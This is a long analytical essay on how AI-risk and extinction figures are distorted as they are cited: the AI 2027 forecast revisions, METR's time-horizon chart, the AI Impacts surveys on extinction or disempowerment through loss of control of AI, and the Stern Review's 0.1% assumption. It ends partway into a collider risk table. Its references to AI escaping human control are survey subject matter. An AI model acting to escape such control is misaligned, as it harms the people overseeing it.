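The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's. The forecasters now thought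 a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, and put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

The group titled the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". At the low end of 35–65%, the more advanced system probably won't arrive in 2027, and "likely" leaves a substantial chance that the superhuman researcher won't either. "After all" is odder, because it implies that the group had predicted 2027, withdrawn the prediction and was now restoring it. The group had spent January correcting that account.

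Some news reports were more careful than that title. In *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 kept the word "likely" and the assumption of no deliberate slowdown. It also gave METR's range for the speed-up and warned that the 80% was METR's own guess. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) says superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year", which is cautious about whether it will arrive but gives only the earliest date.

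### A condition the forecasters hope to break

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but in the same post Lifland and colleagues call a pause, or at least a slower pace, incredibly urgent. If companies and governments take that advice, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher. Readers who remember only the year would then count the forecast as wrong, although it would be neither right nor wrong because its assumption had not held.

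A forecast that assumes no slowdown is higher than the same forecaster's overall figure, which would allow for the chance of a slowdown. Similarly, the engineer's 5% assumes the dam isn't repaired, so it is higher than a figure that allows for the chance of repairs.

The wording of the condition has also changed. The August dates were conditional on going "as fast as is technically feasible". Holding back a model for an extra month of safety tests would break that condition but would hardly count as a substantial slowdown. The difference probably explains little of the shift between August and November, but a strict comparison would have to allow for it.

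The group published a later scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Someone who saw only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily mistake the proposed date for a new forecast and conclude that the forecast had slipped by thirteen years.

### Revision and the broken promise

A reader who took 2027 as a promise would think the forecasters broke it in January 2026 and renewed it in November. A forecaster might give an event a 20% chance of happening in a certain year, lower that to 10%, and then raise it to 55%. Someone who listens only for whether the event will happen that year will hear yes, no and yes, though the forecaster was never close to certain.

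After the forecast dates moved later, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. The second claim is roughly right for a median around 2030, if the decade ends in 2029. The first does not follow, because a median around 2030 means an even chance of arrival before then, and part of that chance can fall in 2027. Marcus also argued that alarming scenarios serve as marketing for companies that want investors to believe AGI is close, an argument that does not depend on the dates.

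Forecasters should revise their estimates as news arrives, and if their revisions all go the same way, they are ignoring a pattern. If Kokotajlo had known in January that his next change would be towards an earlier date, he should have made it then. The subtitle of the April update, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", therefore describes how a good forecaster should behave.

A forecast date can also move later without the forecaster changing their mind. If an event has the same chance of happening each year until it occurs, the median wait stays the same, so each year without the event moves the median date a year later. A newspaper could report this as a new delay every year.

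A revision can still be a reason to doubt a forecast. The most aggressive model gave the recent speed-up less than a 4% chance, which counts against that model. Lifland and colleagues repaired it hurriedly in November, and the resulting dates deserve a wide margin, since they said that they had published quickly and that the modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Readers can follow his advice on planning without deciding which of the group's dates to believe. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

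### METR's time horizon, a measurement read as a duration

Many of these forecasts rely on a chart of what METR calls the "time horizon" of AI models, which is a measurement of existing systems and is unrelated to how far ahead a forecast looks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. People often misread it to mean that an AI can work alone for two hours.

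To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, times the successful attempts, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success. If h is the 50% time horizon, t is the time a human needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when the task's length, t, equals the model's horizon, h. With β = 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 10-hour tasks and 90% of tasks that take about four and a half hours. These shorter task lengths are more relevant to someone who needs reliable work.

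AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a model would need 8 hours for a task that takes a person 40. Describing a 40-hour horizon as "works alone for a week" would therefore exaggerate how long the system runs and understate how quickly it produces results.

An agent that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR tested a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

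METR has issued many such corrections. The people it times have little background knowledge of each task, like new hires, so an experienced employee might need much less time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. In clarifications METR published in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors added that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, and that doubling the horizon does not double the work people can hand over. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR had reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The same author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

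The longest tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the 12 literally, but she still concluded that her January forecasts had been much too conservative. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

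On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its test with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

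Faisal's headline leaves out the 50%, as do many others. Even Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary for specialists, describes the measure as the longest task that the model "can complete". A manager would hardly say that an employee can complete week-long tasks if the employee fails half of them.

The new tests also show how much the result depends on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article claims that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's author puts the long-run trend in the original paper at one doubling every six or seven months. The four-month pace came later. A doubling every seven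 months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, compared with 10 for a doubling every 3.6 months.

The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas one plausible systematic error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But multiplying the horizon by the same amount may not always mean an equal increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

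Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. He calculates that, at 80% success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those that models manage inside OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. This is a strong objection to reading the chart as a record of office work, but a weaker one against METR, which has said all along that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

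Misreading the chart matters because forecasters extrapolate it to get forecast years. METR's author points out that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how quickly the doublings speed up, can move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for choosing this setting. The AI Futures Project has since added two other forecasting methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

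### "Twelve years to save the planet"

Climate reporting produced a famous deadline several years before *AI 2027*. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a special report on global warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The *Guardian* headlined its story "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in twelve years if people didn't address climate change. She later called the remark a joke that nobody should have taken literally.

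Twelve years from 2018 is 2030, a year that appears in two of the IPCC's main findings. The first is that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The second is that in modelled futures where warming stays below 1.5°C or exceeds it only slightly, net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach zero around 2050.

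In the first finding, 2030 is the early end of a 22-year range, much like "as soon as next year" in the AI headlines. In the second, it is a checkpoint toward a temperature target that governments had chosen, and missing it would make that target much harder to meet. Neither finding makes 2030 the year of a catastrophe. The IPCC expected harm to increase with each fraction of a degree, both below and above 1.5°C. In 2019 Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, publicly asked climate protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030.

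Besides frightening readers with an end date that the IPCC never gave, "twelve years" could reassure them that there were still twelve years in which to start cutting emissions. A fall of 45% spread evenly over twelve years requires a cut of about 4.9% every year. If emissions stay flat for the first six years, the same fall requires cuts of about 9.5% a year over the remaining six. The cuts needed were steeper still, because the 45% was measured from 2010 levels and emissions had grown since then.

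Boykoff and Pearman (2019), in *Now or Never*, studied how media coverage of the report shaped the idea of a deadline for climate action. Asayama and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, were more worried about the deadline's political effects. If the date passes and the world looks much the same, the public may decide that scientists raised a false alarm. If people believe the deadline has passed and it is too late to act, they may give up or accept drastic emergency measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

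The IPCC's 2030 date depends on a target and an emissions budget, whereas the year in *AI 2027* was a guess about when a technology would arrive. The cry-wolf problem still applies to both, and for *AI 2027* it began a year before the date, when newspapers reported that the forecast had been pushed back.

Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to take responsibility and openly challenge the deadline, even though others had created it from the report. The AI Futures Project challenged its own deadline in a detailed correction in January 2026, but ten months later it used 2027 in a headline again.

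## How survey answers become what experts believe

Kokotajlo could correct the newspapers because the forecasts were his own. Nobody can correct them on behalf of several hundred survey respondents, and a summary of the respondents' answers may describe an opinion that few of them hold. The best-known example in AI is the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction, which comes from a survey that took respondents about fifteen minutes.

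### What AI Impacts asked in 2022

In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. On the survey's opening page, AI Impacts warned that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for people's "current best guesses".

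Most respondents answered a question in which AI Impacts told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer for the worst effect, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%.

Smaller groups, chosen at random, answered a question about extinction itself. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and the median was again 5%. Another group got the same question with "human inability to control" advanced AI as the cause, and the median was 10%.

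These medians are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be likelier than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was due either to noise or to the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more probable when it matches their picture of the danger.

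None of the three questions had a time horizon. Respondents also disagreed widely. On the outcomes question, 25% put the probability of the extremely bad result at 0%, and 48% put it at 10% or more.

### The claim in the spring of 2023

In *This Changes Everything*, a *New York Times* column published on 12 March, Klein (2023) quoted the control question in full and gave its median correctly. In the next paragraph he asked whether readers would work on a technology with "a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity", leaving out the disempowerment that the question also covered.

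Twelve days later the same newspaper ran an essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023). *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* opened by asking readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. It then said that "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies had taken a survey, and that half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment from future AI. The 700 had written conference papers and did not necessarily work for those companies. The figure of half came from the control question, where 81 of the 162 people who answered gave a chance of at least 10%. Fewer than half gave a chance that high on the extinction question, which is closer to the essay's wording.

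Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin also presented the claim in a talk. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), their organisation's page for the talk, mentions showings to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The page's first takeaway is that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans "go extinct", which is the control question's result with "disempowerment" removed. The two men had kept that word in their essay, which has the same date as the page. In The Singju Post's transcript of the talk, the speaker calls the statistic a surprise and states it twice.

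When Harris and Raskin appeared on *NBC Nightly News*, the programme used the outcomes question instead. According to the transcript in the forum post *Video Link*, it reported that "nearly half" of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which is a fair account of the 48%. The Nation's *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?* kept "almost half" but mentioned only extinction as the outcome. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) appears to have combined the "nearly half" from the outcomes question with the event from the extinction question.

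Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared AI to an incoming asteroid that half of all astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He attributed the same estimate for AI first to "half of AI researchers" and later to "half of all AI researchers", without saying who had answered the survey or what they had read. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* dropped the 10% from its headline, leaving only the belief that AI could cause extinction, which someone who puts the chance at one in a million could also hold.

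The aeroplane and asteroid comparisons make the survey sound more reliable than it is. Engineers who doubt a particular plane have inspected it, and astronomers can calculate an orbit, but the researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had designed. The aeroplane comparison also leaves out the other respondents, a quarter of whom, going by the outcomes question, saw no risk at all.

### The larger survey of 2023

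AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, writing to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. This time, about a quarter of respondents got a version of the extinction question with a 100-year horizon.

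| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes: "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median answer to the control question was again twice the median for the extinction question, but the last column shows that the answers differed little. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median is 5% when 47% of them say 10% or more, and jumps to 10% when 51% do. A writer can therefore report double the risk or almost no difference, depending on whether they quote the medians or the shares.

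Grace and colleagues make one mistake themselves when they describe the shares for the extinction questions as the shares of respondents who gave "greater than" 10%. That can't be right for the control question, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

### The criticisms and Grace's reply

Sundin's May 2023 article, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, called the claim a factoid. His main objection was that only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted had answered the control question, a response rate of 4%. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered this and other complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The count is low because AI Impacts deliberately shows most questions to only a random fraction of respondents, which lets it ask more questions without making the survey longer. People who were never shown a question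 shouldn't be counted as having refused to answer it.

Grace is right about the sample size. A random sample of 162 people can estimate a share near one half to within about eight percentage points, and a group four times as large gave almost the same result in 2023. But Sundin was right that fewer than 700 academics had answered the question.

Grace also rejects the idea that unworried people gave up partway through. About 95% of respondents in 2023 finished the survey, and she calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if all those who didn't had been the least worried. But the claim that spread in 2023 came from the 2022 survey, which only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished. If everyone who dropped out had left before the control question and would have answered below 10%, the share answering at least 10% would fall from about half to a little over a third. The 2023 result makes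 that unlikely, but it wasn't available when the essays appeared.

Self-selection is harder to rule out, because about 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 did not take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that busy senior people generally do the same.

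Grace points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that people could see only three pages before they had to answer a question. The third page mentions extinction. Based on a tiny poll of people who declined, she thinks opposition to the survey might explain about 10% of refusals. If it does, if all these objectors would have answered 0%, and if the other nonrespondents resemble the people who took part, the share giving at least 10% on the control question would fall from 51% to about 47%. On Mitchell's suspicion, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers.

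The best evidence that alarmists did not skew the AI Impacts survey comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little" (the example given for "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this"), the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

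The same result weakens the case for quoting the figure as expert opinion. If people who have hardly considered a question give the same median as their colleagues, the number doesn't owe much to their expertise. Grace, of AI Impacts, comes close to conceding this. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and values them mainly because they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* raises the related puzzle that researchers seem to behave far more calmly in public than their survey answers would suggest. One reply there is that readers may be mistaking looser answers for all-things-considered estimates.

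Dietterich objected to the framing because respondents had to assume that human-level machines will be built. That is true of the outcomes question, but the extinction and control questions contained no such assumption, and in 2023 more people gave answers of at least 10% to those. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey named no mechanism for extinction and no date for the AI that would cause it. This is a valid objection, except to the one version with a 100-year limit. Mitchell is also right that the six venues include neither of the main conferences on AI ethics, so "AI researchers" is too broad a name for the people surveyed.

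Grace herself makes the most damaging criticism of the popular claim. AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% or 10% is literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she thinks extinction may account for a small part of the figure. Klein, Tegmark and the Center for Humane Technology all described the combined event as extinction. The evidence supports the claim that about half of a large group of conference authors, when asked about losing control of AI, put at least a 10% chance on extinction or permanent disempowerment at some unspecified time.

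### How a median became "a 5% chance"

When AI Impacts released the 2023 results in January 2024, most headlines used the median. *Media*, a list of press coverage on Grace's website, includes *New Scientist*'s "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". *Business Insider* wrote "only a 5% chance", so the same number could alarm or reassure readers. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* begins by attributing the 5% to a survey of "the leading AI scientists", as though they had agreed on it.

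Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought there was a 5% chance. On the outcomes question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, but that includes everyone who said 20% or 60%. Since 38% gave at least 10%, at most 20% could have said exactly 5%. Adding "at least" would have made Semafor's sentence accurate. Scientific American wrote that half of respondents predicted "5 percent or more".

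On the outcomes question, the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 because fewer people gave high numbers, while the median stayed at 5%. A reporter could have defended either "AI researchers' fears drop by a third" or "AI researchers' fears unchanged" as a headline, depending on which average they used.

The hopeful answers got less attention. Sundin pointed out that the average respondent in 2022 gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 26% to one that was good on balance, and suggested a mock headline about a 50% chance of paradise. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Gizmodo reported this as the share who gave a "non-zero" chance. Grace's list includes a 2025 *Times* headline, "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity",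 which is far from what these experts predicted.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In a reply in October 2025, she promised the results soon, and in June 2026 the page still listed them as coming soon. By then, the newest published answers were more than two and a half years old.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The wording of a question can matter more for dates than for probabilities. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Respondents' combined forecasts put the chance at 50% by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

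An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations, which has appeared in all three surveys since 2016, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date.

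Estimates also depend on how people are asked to state their uncertainty. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away among people who named years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and found where the average crossed 50%. The result, 2047, therefore averages over two ways of asking the question as well as over 1,714 people.

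News outlets have been choosing between the two dates since the first survey. In 2017, according to Grace's list, *New Scientist* reported that AI would beat us at everything by 2060, while *The Register*, covering the same study, told readers that their jobs might be automated within 120 years. In 2024 *VentureBeat* chose the date for tasks and rounded 2047 to "20 years", but kept the 50% probability.

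Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for machines being able to fully automate every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The questions were nearly identical in both years, so the direction of the change is better evidence about researchers' opinions than either date.

### Experts against superforecasters

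In 2022, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which allows a comparison between specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams to discuss the questions. They estimated how likely AI is to drive humanity extinct by 2100, a question that defined the event and the time horizon more precisely than AI Impacts did. Grace and colleagues list the medians.

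| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts (15) | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but it is based on few people, since the AI, nuclear and biological specialists together numbered 59. The intervals for the AI experts and the superforecasters overlap slightly, so the true gap could be much narrower or much wider than eightfold.

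It is unclear whose estimates to believe. People who already think extinction is probable are more likely to make a career of studying it, which may explain why the existential-risk experts gave the highest estimates, but they have also spent the most time on the question. Superforecasters are used to handling small probabilities, which may matter a great deal. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI changed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. The low answers came from people who first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

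If AI researchers are as suggestible, their 5% could reflect a belief in a much smaller risk. Grace, of AI Impacts, doubts this. She argues that someone whose real guess is one in a million would type 0 or 1 into a percentage box, not 5. She adds that researchers who have thought more about the subject, and so have probably come across other small risks, give similar or slightly higher numbers. Her first argument is a good one for the many people who answered 10% or more, but nobody has tested how they would answer after reading about lightning.

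The subtitle of The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* contrasted the superforecasters with the AI experts, so readers knew from the start that there were two groups. A writer who wants one number can call either group "the experts", and in 2023 there were other surveys to choose from. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In another survey, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Klein and the Center for Humane Technology both used the control question, which had the highest median of any AI Impacts question about catastrophe.

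## How figures change as they are cited again

Some widely quoted extinction figures, unlike a researcher's answer to a survey, did not start as anyone's view on how likely extinction is. One started as a setting in an economic model of climate change, and ten years later a magazine compared it with the chance of dying in a car crash.

### The Stern Review's 0.1% a year

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. To compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the harm avoided a century later, he had to decide how much weight to give people not yet born. Economists often reduce that weight for each year that passes because people prefer to have good things sooner. Stern rejected this reason on ethical grounds but accepted another, that later generations might not exist. He assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each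 year and reduced the weight by that much. (He allowed separately for future people being richer.) Over a century the assumed chance of extinction comes to 9.5%, so a benefit a hundred years away counts for 90.5% of the same benefit today.

In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk*, Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote that Stern wanted the highest discount rate he could justify, and that 0.1% was about as high as he could go without sounding alarmist. A higher rate weakens the case for cutting emissions because it gives future people less weight, so Stern was making his own argument harder to win, but the same choice makes the argument easier in a report about extinction. Another commenter worked out that, taken literally, a constant 0.1% annual risk of extinction gives civilisation less than a 1 in 20,000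 chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) said that the Stern Review "suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year". "Suggested" can mean "proposed for the sake of argument" or "gave reason to believe". A full-page pull quote in the same report wrongly adopted the second meaning. It repeated the sentence, added "If this estimate is correct", and concluded that extinction is "more than five times" as likely as a car crash to kill a typical person. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traced these steps and noted that the report acknowledges elsewhere that nobody can estimate the annual risk of extinction robustly.

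Robinson Meyer then built an article in *The Atlantic* around the comparison, which appeared in the subtitle without the "if". The arithmetic was correct, since about one American in 9,395 dies in a crash each year, and 0.1% is 9.4 times that. But officials calculate the crash risk from recorded deaths, while the 0.1% came from Stern's decision about how to discount.

A critic on Tumblr spotted the problem within days. The report's writers published a note that conceded the point and linked to the critique, and they persuaded *The Atlantic* to change its text. In its correction, the magazine accurately described its error as presenting "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate", but it gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year. Sandman pointed out that Stern's figure was 0.001. A yearly chance of 0.01 would mean a 63% chance of extinction within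 a century.

Other writers made their own changes. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, told *Fortune*'s readers what the Stern Review's writers "believe", and converted a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a crash to 1.2% instead of 0.8%. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* called the people behind the 0.1% "scientists". HughPickens.com, summarising Meyer for the technology site Slashdot in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, credited the 0.1% to the foundation that had published the 2016 report, and limited it to extinction from climate change or an accidental nuclear war. Beard is emphatic that Stern's number was never the chance of extinction from climate change. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* later described the comparison as something "we've previously estimated", and raised "more than five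 times" to "at least 9.5 times".

People often repeat a model's inputs and outputs as predictions. In an example from Sandman, Marty Meltzer, a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), fed assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a program in 2004 and got 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. News reports said the CDC had "predicted" this many deaths from bird flu.

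### The Oxford poll of 2008

Writers who cite Stern's 9.5% often put a second number beside it, a 19% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100. That figure is the median of participants' best guesses in a survey at a four-day conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) call the survey "informal" in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median guesses for separate causes were 5% each for superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), 4% for all wars together, and 2% for an engineered pandemic.

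Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they listed several biases that could have distorted the rest. They didn't report how many people answered. The respondents were also not a random sample of experts, because they had chosen to attend four days of discussion about global catastrophe.

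Later citations can keep the survey's warning. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* does so in two sentences, calling the survey "informal" and saying its results should be taken with a grain of salt. Oxford University's repository, however, classes the survey as a published report and gives its peer-review status as "Reviewed (other)", so readers who find it there are likely to take it for more formal research than it was.

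Even specialists have dropped a qualifier when citing an estimate. Beard and two colleagues reviewed 67 published probability claims in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. According to Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, they wrote in their appendix that the Oxford poll's predictions had no time frame. This is a mistake, as Aird thought, because Sandberg and Bostrom give the year 2100 in the first paragraph of their report on the poll.

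Aird rightly left Stern's number out of the database, noting that it "was not actually meant as an estimate". But one copy of the spreadsheet gives the poll a score of 10 in a column headed "Subjective Quality Weighting", compared with 3 for the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 for every other source with a score. It isn't clear who chose the weights. Another column converts the poll's 19% over the 92 years to 2100 into 20.47% for a full century, adding two decimal places to a rough guess.

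The spreadsheet also shows a mean of 18.2% per century, which is an unweighted average of eight figures that describe different events. One is the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that our present civilisation will survive the century. Losing civilisation would be much less severe than human extinction, and without Rees's figure the mean falls to 13.5%.

The person who started the forum thread had been telling people that the chance of extinction this century was "~10% or 5-19%", and listed four sources: the Oxford poll, the Stern Review, a Vox article that cited the poll, and the 2016 report, which cited both the poll and Stern. The 5% came from the Vox article, and the poster didn't know where Vox had found it. The rest of the evidence consisted of an informal guess and a modelling assumption. The poster knew that Stern's figure was an assumption and admitted that the evidence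 was weak. One reader still replied that they were "thoroughly shocked" that knowledgeable people put the risk so high, and wondered whether every other cause was now unimportant by comparison.

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, concluded that nobody had estimated extinction risk with a rigorous method suited to the task. When better estimates are hard to find, someone who needs a number for a talk is likely to use whichever one is already circulating.

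### Upper limits at a particle collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists, one led by Wit Busza and the other by Arnon Dar, explained why theory made this very unlikely. They also looked for evidence that did not depend on the theory.

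Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions easily produced killer strangelets, the Moon would be gone and astronomers would see far more stars exploding. The two groups used the Moon's survival and the observed rate of supernovae to calculate upper limits on the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives their results for RHIC's planned ten years. The last column shows each limit multiplied by a world population of six billion, as Kent did for two of them.

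| Evidence | Assumptions | Upper limit, first version | Upper limit, revised | Expected deaths at the latest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
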